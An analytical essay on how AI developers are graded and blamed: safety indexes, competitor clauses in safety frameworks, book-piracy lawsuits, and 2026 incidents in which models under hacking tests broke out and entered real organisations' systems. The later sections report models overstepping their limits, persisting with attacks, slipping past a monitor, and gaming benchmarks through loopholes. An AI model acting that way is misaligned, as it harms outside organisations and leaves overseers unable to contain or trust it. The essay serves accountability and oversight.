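Publishing a policy costs a company very little. In Chatterji and Toffel's study, cheap opportunities to improve led poorly rated firms to act, but several of the lowest-rated AI companies left such opportunities unused. Investors used KLD's ratings to decide which shares to buy, and customers pass a restaurant's grade as they enter. But an AI developer may lose few sales over an F from a nonprofit, and if so, it has little reason to make even easy improvements.

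It is also unclear whether the index caused the improvements that did occur, because there was no comparison group of similar companies without grades and the law was changing at the same time. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

Tests of the models themselves depend less on disclosure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on one by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, that covers 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing its task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content they process,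 so a company's rank can vary widely between measures. The tests also don't measure whether a company's staff can safely report a problem.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford avoid part of this problem by trying to measure only disclosure. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that other products are built on, against 100 indicators. These cover what a developer reveals about matters such as its training data, computing power and how people use the model.

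| Edition | Highest score | Lowest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 | 37 |
| May 2024 | BigCode, a project of Hugging Face and ServiceNow, 85 | Adept, 33 | 58 |
| December 2025 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | 41 |

Amazon, the lowest in 2023, rose to 41 in 2024 and scored 39 in 2025. AI21 Labs, which also started near the bottom, went from 25 to 75 and then to 66. Meta led in 2023, reached 60 in 2024 and fell to 31 in 2025.

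For the 2023 edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves, but for the 2024 edition they asked developers to submit reports, which could include facts the developers had never published. Some of the increase in the average therefore came from asking developers directly. The average also rose because Inflection, the second-lowest company in 2023, did not appear in 2024. In 2025 the researchers introduced new indicators, on subjects such as how developers acquire data and monitor use, and added xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek. These changes partly explain the fall in the average that year.

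Amazon's improvement is still good evidence that a poorly rated company can respond to a public score, since regression to the mean is unlikely to more than triple a score and keep it there. But the improvement shows that Amazon became more open, not that it became safer. In principle, a developer could receive full marks while disclosing that it does almost no testing. Openness helps mainly by letting critics see what a company does and judge it on that.

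### Fixed standards and rankings

Grading on a curve gives the best companies an A even if the whole industry performs badly, so it can hide a failing that every company shares, such as the solvent firms' missing alarms.

The AI Safety Index grades companies against fixed standards, not on a curve. The nine companies averaged 1.27 in July 2026, roughly a D+. On a curve, Anthropic would have received an A instead of a C+. The difference is greatest in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Six companies received an F there and none did better than a D+, so on a curve a company without a credible plan would have looked average.

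Even with fixed standards, reviewers can be influenced by what is normal in the industry. They have spent years reading the same companies' documents, and a detailed framework may impress them partly because most of the others are so thin. One reviewer wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B−. The panel may have given more weight to the framework's detail, which it judged the best in the industry, but it is hard to rule out that it partly graded Anthropic relative to other companies.

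The choice of standard also reflects what the rater wants. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. A rater who thinks such a ban would be a mistake could reasonably leave this indicator out, which would change the scores slightly.

Readers tend to turn grades back into a ranking. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the low grades, but also that Anthropic ranked first and that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. Meta would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai fell below that. A company that cares only about its rank can therefore gain when its rivals' scores fall.

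Letter grades can also hide improvement at the bottom of the scale. Mistral could double its score and still have an F, which is the grade most people see. An F at that level resembles the capped blame in the worked model. The institute also publishes the numerical scores, which reduces the problem, but only if the people whose opinion matters to Mistral read them.

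## AI safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Firms that defend a practice by saying everyone does it usually do so after something has gone wrong. Several AI companies have made a similar defense in advance, in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which safeguards different dangerous capabilities require. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the company weaken or withhold safeguards because of what its competitors do. A company that relies on such a clause can hardly claim ignorance later, since it has already described both the danger and the precaution.

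Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Marginal risk is the risk a product adds to a stated baseline, so it depends heavily on which baseline the company picks. Suppose a terrorist group has a 2% chance of making a biological weapon with textbooks and search engines, 5% with the help of a competitor's model already on sale, and 6% with a new model. The new model adds four percentage points of risk compared with a world without AI, but only one compared with a world that already has the competitor's model. A company could also compare the new model with its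 own previous one, or with whatever was available in 2023.

Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is often a sensible measure, partly because the total risk from a model is hard to estimate. They object to using competitors as the baseline, a practice that is unusual in other industries. European transport rules require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, but it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The nearest parallel is in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already hold may add little risk, but those laboratories, unlike AI companies, work under strict official oversight.

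### What the companies wrote in 2025

The six companies differed in how openly they referred to competitors. Amazon asked whether its model gave attackers more help than "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may include rival models. Microsoft explicitly included open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta went further and treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this test means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because an attacker could use the other one. It is unclear how Meta applies the test.

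Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described more directly what a competitor's conduct would allow them to do.

| Company and date of policy | What could lead it to lower its safeguards | Conditions in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate |
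| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities have weaker security | None |

OpenAI calls a capability "High" if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open a new one.

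OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the other developer and to share information that proves it. OpenAI says the aim is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". But the promise only requires OpenAI to be more protective than its careless rival, so if that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could give up most of its own and still keep its word. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared, even though OpenAI's short announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also listed the conditions.

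Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal team that judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of those companies' safeguards. The four conditions do not apply to this judgement. But OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning when it releases a major model, so outsiders may still be able to see how much a rival's conduct mattered.

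In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the idea, writing that certain safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was much narrower. It allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The broader clause dates from October 2024.

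### What changed in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to certain safeguards but reserved the right to lower them. Anthropic rewrote the policy that month as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, separates the safeguards the company expects to maintain whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

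What Anthropic plans to do itself can differ widely from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not get such help from the model or steal it, which would probably require much stronger security. Critics who want a fixed standard can therefore use Anthropic's recommendation for the industry.

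Three further commitments depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
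- If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic also restricted its own use of the argument from marginal risk. If it believes AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk, and it continues partly because competitors would create much of that risk anyway, it must publish what it knows about those competitors and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. These rules make the argument harder to use and easier to criticise, but Anthropic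 still decides whether it justifies the company's own conduct.

Supporters and critics disagree about how much the rewrite changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The writer concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the same post at LessWrong, another forum, thought Anthropic had clearly presented the earlier policy as unconditional, which made the change "massive".

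The October 2024 clause supports the first view, since nobody who read it could have thought the safeguards were guaranteed. But Anthropic now describes the earlier policy as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Most readers would have understood it that way, so the commenter has the better case about what Anthropic led people to expect. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), a later revision added that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

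OpenAI's policy is changing. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company considered its framework a poor fit for the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and another model, Astra, had possibly reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the same two developments.

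In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, and still linked to the 2025 announcement as its framework. It had apparently not made the expected update first. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It is unclear whether the rewritten framework will still include the competitor clause.

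OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to European law, while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, including where that goes beyond legal requirements. A competitor clause in a voluntary policy cannot release a company from a legal duty. European rules are not entirely clear on whether companies may take competitors' models into account. Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as permitting comparisons with open models when a company decides how well to secure its systems, but they are less sure that it permits them for other safeguards.

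### The case for refusing to act alone

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one of the models will help anybody plan a cyberattack. If every attacker knows this and can easily switch, the other company's safeguards stop nobody. They still cost money and inconvenience legitimate customers whose requests they wrongly block.

According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing power for the work it covers. A rival without such monitoring could do about a fifth more of that work on the same computers. If the company that monitors falls behind as a result and its customers switch to the rival, more people end up using the less safe product.

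Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

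Strict promises may also discourage honesty. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises Anthropic's concern that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting this could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A company in that position will be tempted to decide that its model is still below the threshold. It may report more accurately if it has made a promise it can realistically keep.

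These are serious arguments, and the one about honesty applies even if competitors behave well. The argument about influence depends on a forecast. Anthropic wrote in the same policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Green's conditions would require the harm of refusing to be unavoidable, and a company that stops one dangerous project may still have the money, staff and reputation to do safety research. Most developers probably consider themselves more responsible than their rivals, and any developer that does can make the same argument.

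### Checking a competitor's model

Before a company uses a competitor clause, it has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues consider each of these very difficult to establish and note that the companies had not explained how they would establish any of them.

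Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model needed them. In 2026, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, by its chief scientist's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. A company has much less information about a rival's model and may have to rely on press releases and published test results, which can overstate the model's abilities. If it overestimates the rival's model, it will lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

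A rival's safeguards are also hard to assess. Companies keep some of them secret, and an outsider who sends a model dangerous requests can observe whether it refuses but not, for example, how quickly staff would investigate the account. Two companies may achieve similar protection by different methods, so the absence of a familiar safeguard is weak evidence of worse protection. It helps when companies test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but most competitors have no such arrangement. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone a rival's.

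The company then has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable. In 2025, Anthropic wrote of a "small" increase and OpenAI of a "meaningful" one. Both terms leave plenty of room for interpretation.

If a company makes each of the three judgements correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all three right only about 51% of the time. In practice, its errors may well be biased towards concluding that its rival is both capable and careless, because that conclusion saves it money.

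### When a rival's risk replaces one's own

Even a company with perfect information could increase total risk by copying its least careful rival, depending on the kind of harm.

If a company removes its safeguards because a rival's model is unsafe, the total risk from deliberate misuse stays the same only if attackers already know about the rival's model. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack. All of them know the company's famous chatbot, but only 40 know that an obscure rival's model would help them. Those 40 get help even while the famous chatbot refuses everyone, and all 100 get it once the company removes the safeguards. The company is then no worse than its rival, but its decision has more than doubled the number of attackers who get help.

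Attackers also need to be able to switch models easily. They often can, but a downloadable model may require expensive computers and technical skill, whereas a chatbot needs only a browser. The second unsafe model must also add nothing to what attackers can do with the first, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely. One model might be better at finding a flaw in a bank's software and the other at writing the program that exploits it, so an attacker with both could do more than an attacker with either alone.

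Accidents are simpler because they grow with the number of users. Suppose that without a safeguard, a model gives dangerously wrong medical advice to one user in a million each month. A rival with 10 million users and no safeguard harms about 10 people a month. If a company with 100 million users removes the same safeguard, it harms about 100 more people a month. The harm the rival was already causing does not reduce the harm to these people. The same reasoning applies to chatbots that worsen a user's mental illness or assist a suicide.

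A competitor's conduct is even less of an excuse when the danger is that a company loses control of its own system. Suppose *n* companies each have a most advanced system with an independent 1% chance of a serious loss of control. The chance that all *n* systems stay under control is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Companies with such a system | Chance of at least one loss of control | Added by the last company |
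|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00 points |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
| 5 | 4.90% | 0.96 points |
| 6 | 5.85% | 0.95 points |

The sixth company adds only about 5% less risk than it would if it were the only one, even though its five rivals have already made the world more dangerous.

The total depends on the assumption that the systems fail independently. If all six had the same hidden flaw and would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total would stay at 1% and the sixth company would add nothing. Some overlap is plausible because companies train their models in similar ways. But systems that escaped could interact and make one another harder to stop, which could make the total harm worse than the table indicates.

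These figures also provide a way to test the argument about influence. A sixth company that stays in the race could offset its own 1% if its research, example or lobbying made its five rivals safer. To leave the total no higher than if it had stayed out, it would have to cut the risk at each rival, including the least cooperative, by about a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%. That may be achievable, but a company that makes this argument should be able to name safeguards its rivals adopted because of its influence.

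Courts may not accept the argument from marginal risk either. Williams and colleagues compare AI companies to five asbestos mines that employ the same worker in turn, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could say that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had taken precautions, because the others did not. Some courts would still hold every mine liable. An AI company that withdraws a safeguard in response to a competitor has a further problem, because adopting the safeguard showed that it had foreseen the harm.

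### How the least careful company sets the level

Suppose six AI companies all have safeguards at level 8 on the ten-unit scale used for the solvent firms, and one drops to 2. Critics who judge by the median would still expect 8 from everyone, because one defector does not move the median. Competitor clauses make the defector much more important, because each of the other five can cite its weaker safeguards to justify weakening their own. If each promises only to remain slightly more protective than the defector, all five can drop to 3.

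The median is then also 3, and this low norm can sustain itself, as in the worked model. If the defector later drops to 1, the others can drop to 2 in response.

OpenAI's requirement that overall risk must not rise meaningfully should prevent some of this, but each company applies such a test only to its own decision. If six companies in turn each add half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each can call its own addition small, even though together they have added three points. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned that using marginal risk could lead to this kind of "risk creep". Williams and colleagues think it is especially plausible if no regulator tracks the total.

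Competition makes the drop more likely. A company that could safely ignore one careless rival may still weaken its safeguards because it worries that the other four will use their clauses first and leave it alone with the expense. The drop could happen even though all six companies might prefer to stay at 8 if they could be sure the others would too.

The best reason for making some promises conditional is that a company that would be ruined by acting alone may be willing to act together with its competitors. By promising publicly to do so, it can assure them that it won't undercut them. Anthropic's commitment to match the protection of careful competitors works this way. Its weakness is that it applies only if all the developers of highly capable models can show that the risk is contained. If five can and a sixth cannot, Anthropic no longer has to match the five, although it would still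 have its own planned safeguards. A promise to match most competitors, or the most careful ones, would give a single laggard less power over everyone else.

### Companies that matched a more careful rival

Companies sometimes copy improvements too. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023 and later said it hoped to set an example for others. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and ten more organisations had published theirs by October 2025. Governments had also asked for such frameworks, and legal deadlines were approaching, so Anthropic's example was not the only reason others published them.

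Competitor clauses spread in much the same way. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had none in their first frameworks. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, and OpenAI added one that April. The timing does not prove that they copied Anthropic, but a company can't control which parts of its policy rivals copy.

Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguards can improve safety by comparing the company with the best firm in the industry. Suppose a rival finds a cheap way to detect users who are planning a biological attack and publishes evidence that it works. Anthropic would then have to try to do at least as well, even if four other companies ignored the discovery. The promise covers only safeguards that cost Anthropic no more than they cost the rival. Like any comparison with the best firm, it also gives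 the company already ahead no reason to go further.

OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face incident is evidence that a company can slow down without waiting for its competitors. It paused about two weeks of training, put its largest planned run on hold, and later held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the stricter isolation and monitoring it introduced at the same time. But OpenAI was responding to its own accident under intense public scrutiny, and the pauses lasted weeks or months, so they don't show that a company could sustain a pause of several years while its rivals continued.

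The clearest recent case of matching involves embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company to examine its models and safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting them without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Evaluators with access to both companies could compare safeguards that neither would show the other, so it would be much harder for either company to invoke a competitor clause based on guesswork. It is unclear whether either has carried out its pledge.

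## Who was blamed for shared practices in AI development

AI companies have already had to answer for two practices that several of them shared. Some used books from pirate libraries to develop their models, and authors sued them. Several also ran hacking tests that failed to contain their models, which then entered the computer systems of real organisations.

### Books from pirate libraries

Books are valuable for training language models because they are long and well edited. Pirate libraries such as Library Genesis (LibGen) offer millions of them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup described in June 2025 how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies in 2021 and 2022. The co-founder who began the downloading knew the books were pirated. In 2024 Anthropic began spending many millions of dollars to buy and scan printed books, but it kept the pirated files.

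According to Judge Vince Chhabria's June 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta first approached publishers for licences and discussed spending up to $100 million. When this effort made little progress, staff referred the question to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the company used pirate libraries instead.

Both companies relied on fair use, the rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Alsup held that training a model on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He doubted that any company could show it needed to pirate books it could have bought. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training. He ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors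 suing it offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He also warned that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases.

Meta therefore won on this point two days after Anthropic lost. Anthropic then faced a trial against a large class of copyright owners, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. Statutory damages normally start at $750 a work and can reach $150,000 for wilful infringement, so a jury could have awarded between about $360 million and $72 billion. The two companies had done much the same thing. The results differed because the judges classified the downloading differently and the authors who sued Meta argued their case badly, neither of which affects what a company deserves.

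Neither company's main defence was that other developers did the same, and neither ruling depended on how many had. But in an internal Meta email that became public during the case, a manager called LibGen essential for matching the best models and added that OpenAI and Mistral were known by word of mouth to use it. A rumour like this is poor evidence that a practice is acceptable, and it can also spread the practice, because each company that acts on the rumour makes it more believable to the next.

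Both companies knew where the books came from, so neither could claim ignorance, and each could have stopped without waiting for the others. If seven million books had cost $15 each, Anthropic would have paid $105 million, about 7% of its later settlement. That is a large expense for a company founded in 2021, so competitive pressure may be a partial excuse. But a start-up can train on fewer books, so the pressure does not meet Green's conditions for a justification, which require harm that the company could not avoid.

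The settlement did not protect other developers. Two authors sued Apple in the same month, accusing it of using pirated books. That December, the journalist John Carreyrou and several other writers sued six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They objected that class settlements let AI companies resolve valuable claims for too little money. Most other developers disclose little about their training data, so it is hard to judge how far they have changed their methods. Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges, but it gives developers an option each can take alone, which is to buy the books.

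### Hacking tests that reached real organisations

Developers test how well their models can hack to learn which safeguards to add before release. In a common exercise, the model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional organisation's computers. The developer usually switches off the safeguards that would block this, so the exercise is safe only if the model cannot reach real computers. Several developers used test environments built by Irregular, a security company founded in Tel Aviv in 2023.

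On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. All three happened in tests that involved Irregular. The models had internet access, although their prompts stated that they did not.

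Meta reported a similar intrusion in August, as Griffin and Metz describe in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. OpenAI had disclosed another earlier that week, and an unnamed source told them that it happened in the same Irregular evaluation. Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May, during an Irregular test. This became public in September, and the Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google had known since late July.

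| Company | When it learned | When it told the public | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July |
| Anthropic (first three cases) | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic reviewed its own tests |
| Meta | Late July | 5 August | The Information published a report that day |
| Google | Late July | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it |

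The earlier dates for OpenAI and Hugging Face come from OpenAI's August technical report and from Fortune. The "late July" date for Meta is based on Irregular's statement that it notified all the relevant developers then. Irregular had heard from Anthropic on 27 July, so Anthropic's search may well have helped reveal the other cases.

### Whom the companies held responsible

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It wrote that both companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking internet access beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone."

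Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said that Meta's model had behaved much like other companies' models in earlier incidents. Irregular's spokesperson likewise said, in Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*, that the problem was exactly the one Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

This comparison is useful to security staff, since one repair may solve the problem for everyone, but it is a weak defence. Each developer decided to give its model to Irregular for a hacking test, and each could have asked for proof that the test environment was not connected to the internet. Since they seem to have relied on the same contractor, the number of companies affected is almost no evidence of whether their level of care was reasonable.

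According to The Tribune, Google said that the incident did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model had "acted appropriately." But others in the industry regarded the break-ins as a serious failure of containment.

Anthropic's experience is a reason to doubt Google's defence. In July, Anthropic also drew attention to a model that had stopped after identifying its target as real. It later reran the model from various points in the incident, and in most reruns the model continued its attack, so Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky. Google has three runs instead of one, but a model that stopped only half the time would still stop three times in a row one time in eight. Gemini also stopped each time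 only after it had entered somebody's systems.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developer intends. Its later assessment described two faults in the models themselves. They tended to interpret evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and they persisted with a task even when this could cause harm. One model, Mythos 5, kept taking offensive action in reruns that made it clearer the target was real, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said they believed.

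This revision affects who deserves blame. A contractor can be at fault for an open connection, but once the model's behaviour is part of the explanation, a developer that blames only its contractor leaves out its own contribution, which was training the model.

The same assessment disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found it while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and will investigate all four incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

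### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review and found the first signs of internet access. It has since introduced monitors that can block dangerous actions during a test, and requirements for contractors before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. METR's investigators will have access to Anthropic's staff, who may share confidential information with them. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks.

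Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident to test its models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the result to the real world. One of its new monitoring systems would have missed the original incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

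OpenAI tightened its isolation and monitoring and paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Google notified the three companies and the federal authorities. Irregular, the contractor at the centre of most of these incidents, said that it had fixed all the known problems on its side. It also planned a white paper on how to run such tests safely, which would help set the industry's standard practice if developers adopted its advice.

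### Whether the companies should have known

The companies were testing models because those models might be able to break into computers, so they had good reason to know the general danger. Anthropic acknowledged that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the environment contains the model. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the particular fault. An honest mistake of fact can be a complete excuse, but a simple check of the connection would have revealed this one.

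Anthropic's review suggests that looking for the problem was not very difficult. The company found the first three cases within two days, although it missed another, so a quick search was not enough. Checking a test environment also does not put a company at a serious disadvantage, as a long pause in development might, so any of the developers could have done it alone. OpenAI's incident involving Hugging Face was different because its models escaped from an environment that did isolate them. The clearer failure in that case was the lack of monitoring.

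Other industries already take more care. In Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says many people in cybersecurity would regard Anthropic's mistake as "sloppy." Security firms routinely test dangerous software in isolation, and clients expect them to make sure the isolation works. Martin thinks a mainstream security company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and perhaps regulatory action. The security industry is the fairer comparison for an AI developer doing a security company's work, even if the developer looks average next to other AI developers.

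### Whether disclosing first attracted more blame

When Martin made his criticism at the end of July, the public knew only about OpenAI and Anthropic. Gregory Allen, a former US Defense Department official, pointed out in the same article that Anthropic had found the intrusions because it looked for them, and that nobody knew how common such hacking was. A company that did not look would have had nothing to disclose and received no criticism.

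Officials also focused first on the companies that disclosed first. By early August a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about Hugging Face. The White House invited all four companies to discuss voluntary security testing. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating AI companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and apparently plans to send demands to others. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before.

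This is only weak evidence that candour led to the subpoenas. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person familiar with the inquiry as saying the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI's July disclosure. The subpoenas also ask about marketing and privacy. Both companies have since reported or faced reports of further incidents, including some in which models tried to access government websites. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the FTC has not said whether it has found any violation.

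Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for the harm their products cause. At an event in September, he compared AI to a tool that follows someone's instructions, and said nobody would then ask what to do about the tool. On this view, Google cannot defend itself by praising Gemini's conduct. The comparison is less helpful for dividing responsibility between a developer and a contractor when both helped give the instructions.

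Even if these companies did not suffer for speaking first, companies still have an incentive to stay silent. Suppose critics give a company 5 points of blame for admitting an intrusion, 8 for concealing one that is later exposed, and none if it is never exposed. A company that cares only about blame will admit the intrusion only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 62.5%. If critics gave 3 points for an admission and 12 for an exposed concealment, the company would admit the intrusion whenever it put that chance above 25%.

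By that reasoning, Google deserves more blame for its seven weeks of silence than it has received for the intrusions. Meta spoke much sooner, but only on the day a news site reported the incident. Later companies also had an advantage over Anthropic because they could describe their incidents as similar to earlier ones.

### Comparing a careful company with its rivals

Anthropic ended its July announcement by listing differences between its own incidents and OpenAI's. For example, Anthropic had found its incidents by searching its records, and its models had used an open connection instead of escaping. The differences are real, but the comparison makes OpenAI's conduct the benchmark. People who debate AI safety disagree about whether a company deserves credit for being better than its rivals when all may be falling short.

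Those who favour comparison argue that calling a company untrustworthy is almost meaningless unless the critic says what it is being compared with. Customers, prospective employees and officials have to choose among the companies that exist. Company heads also make many decisions at once under uncertainty, so some broken promises may be errors or honest changes of mind. Perhaps the best argument is that the company that publishes most gives critics most to criticise, and if it gets more blame than a secretive rival, other companies will learn to publish less.

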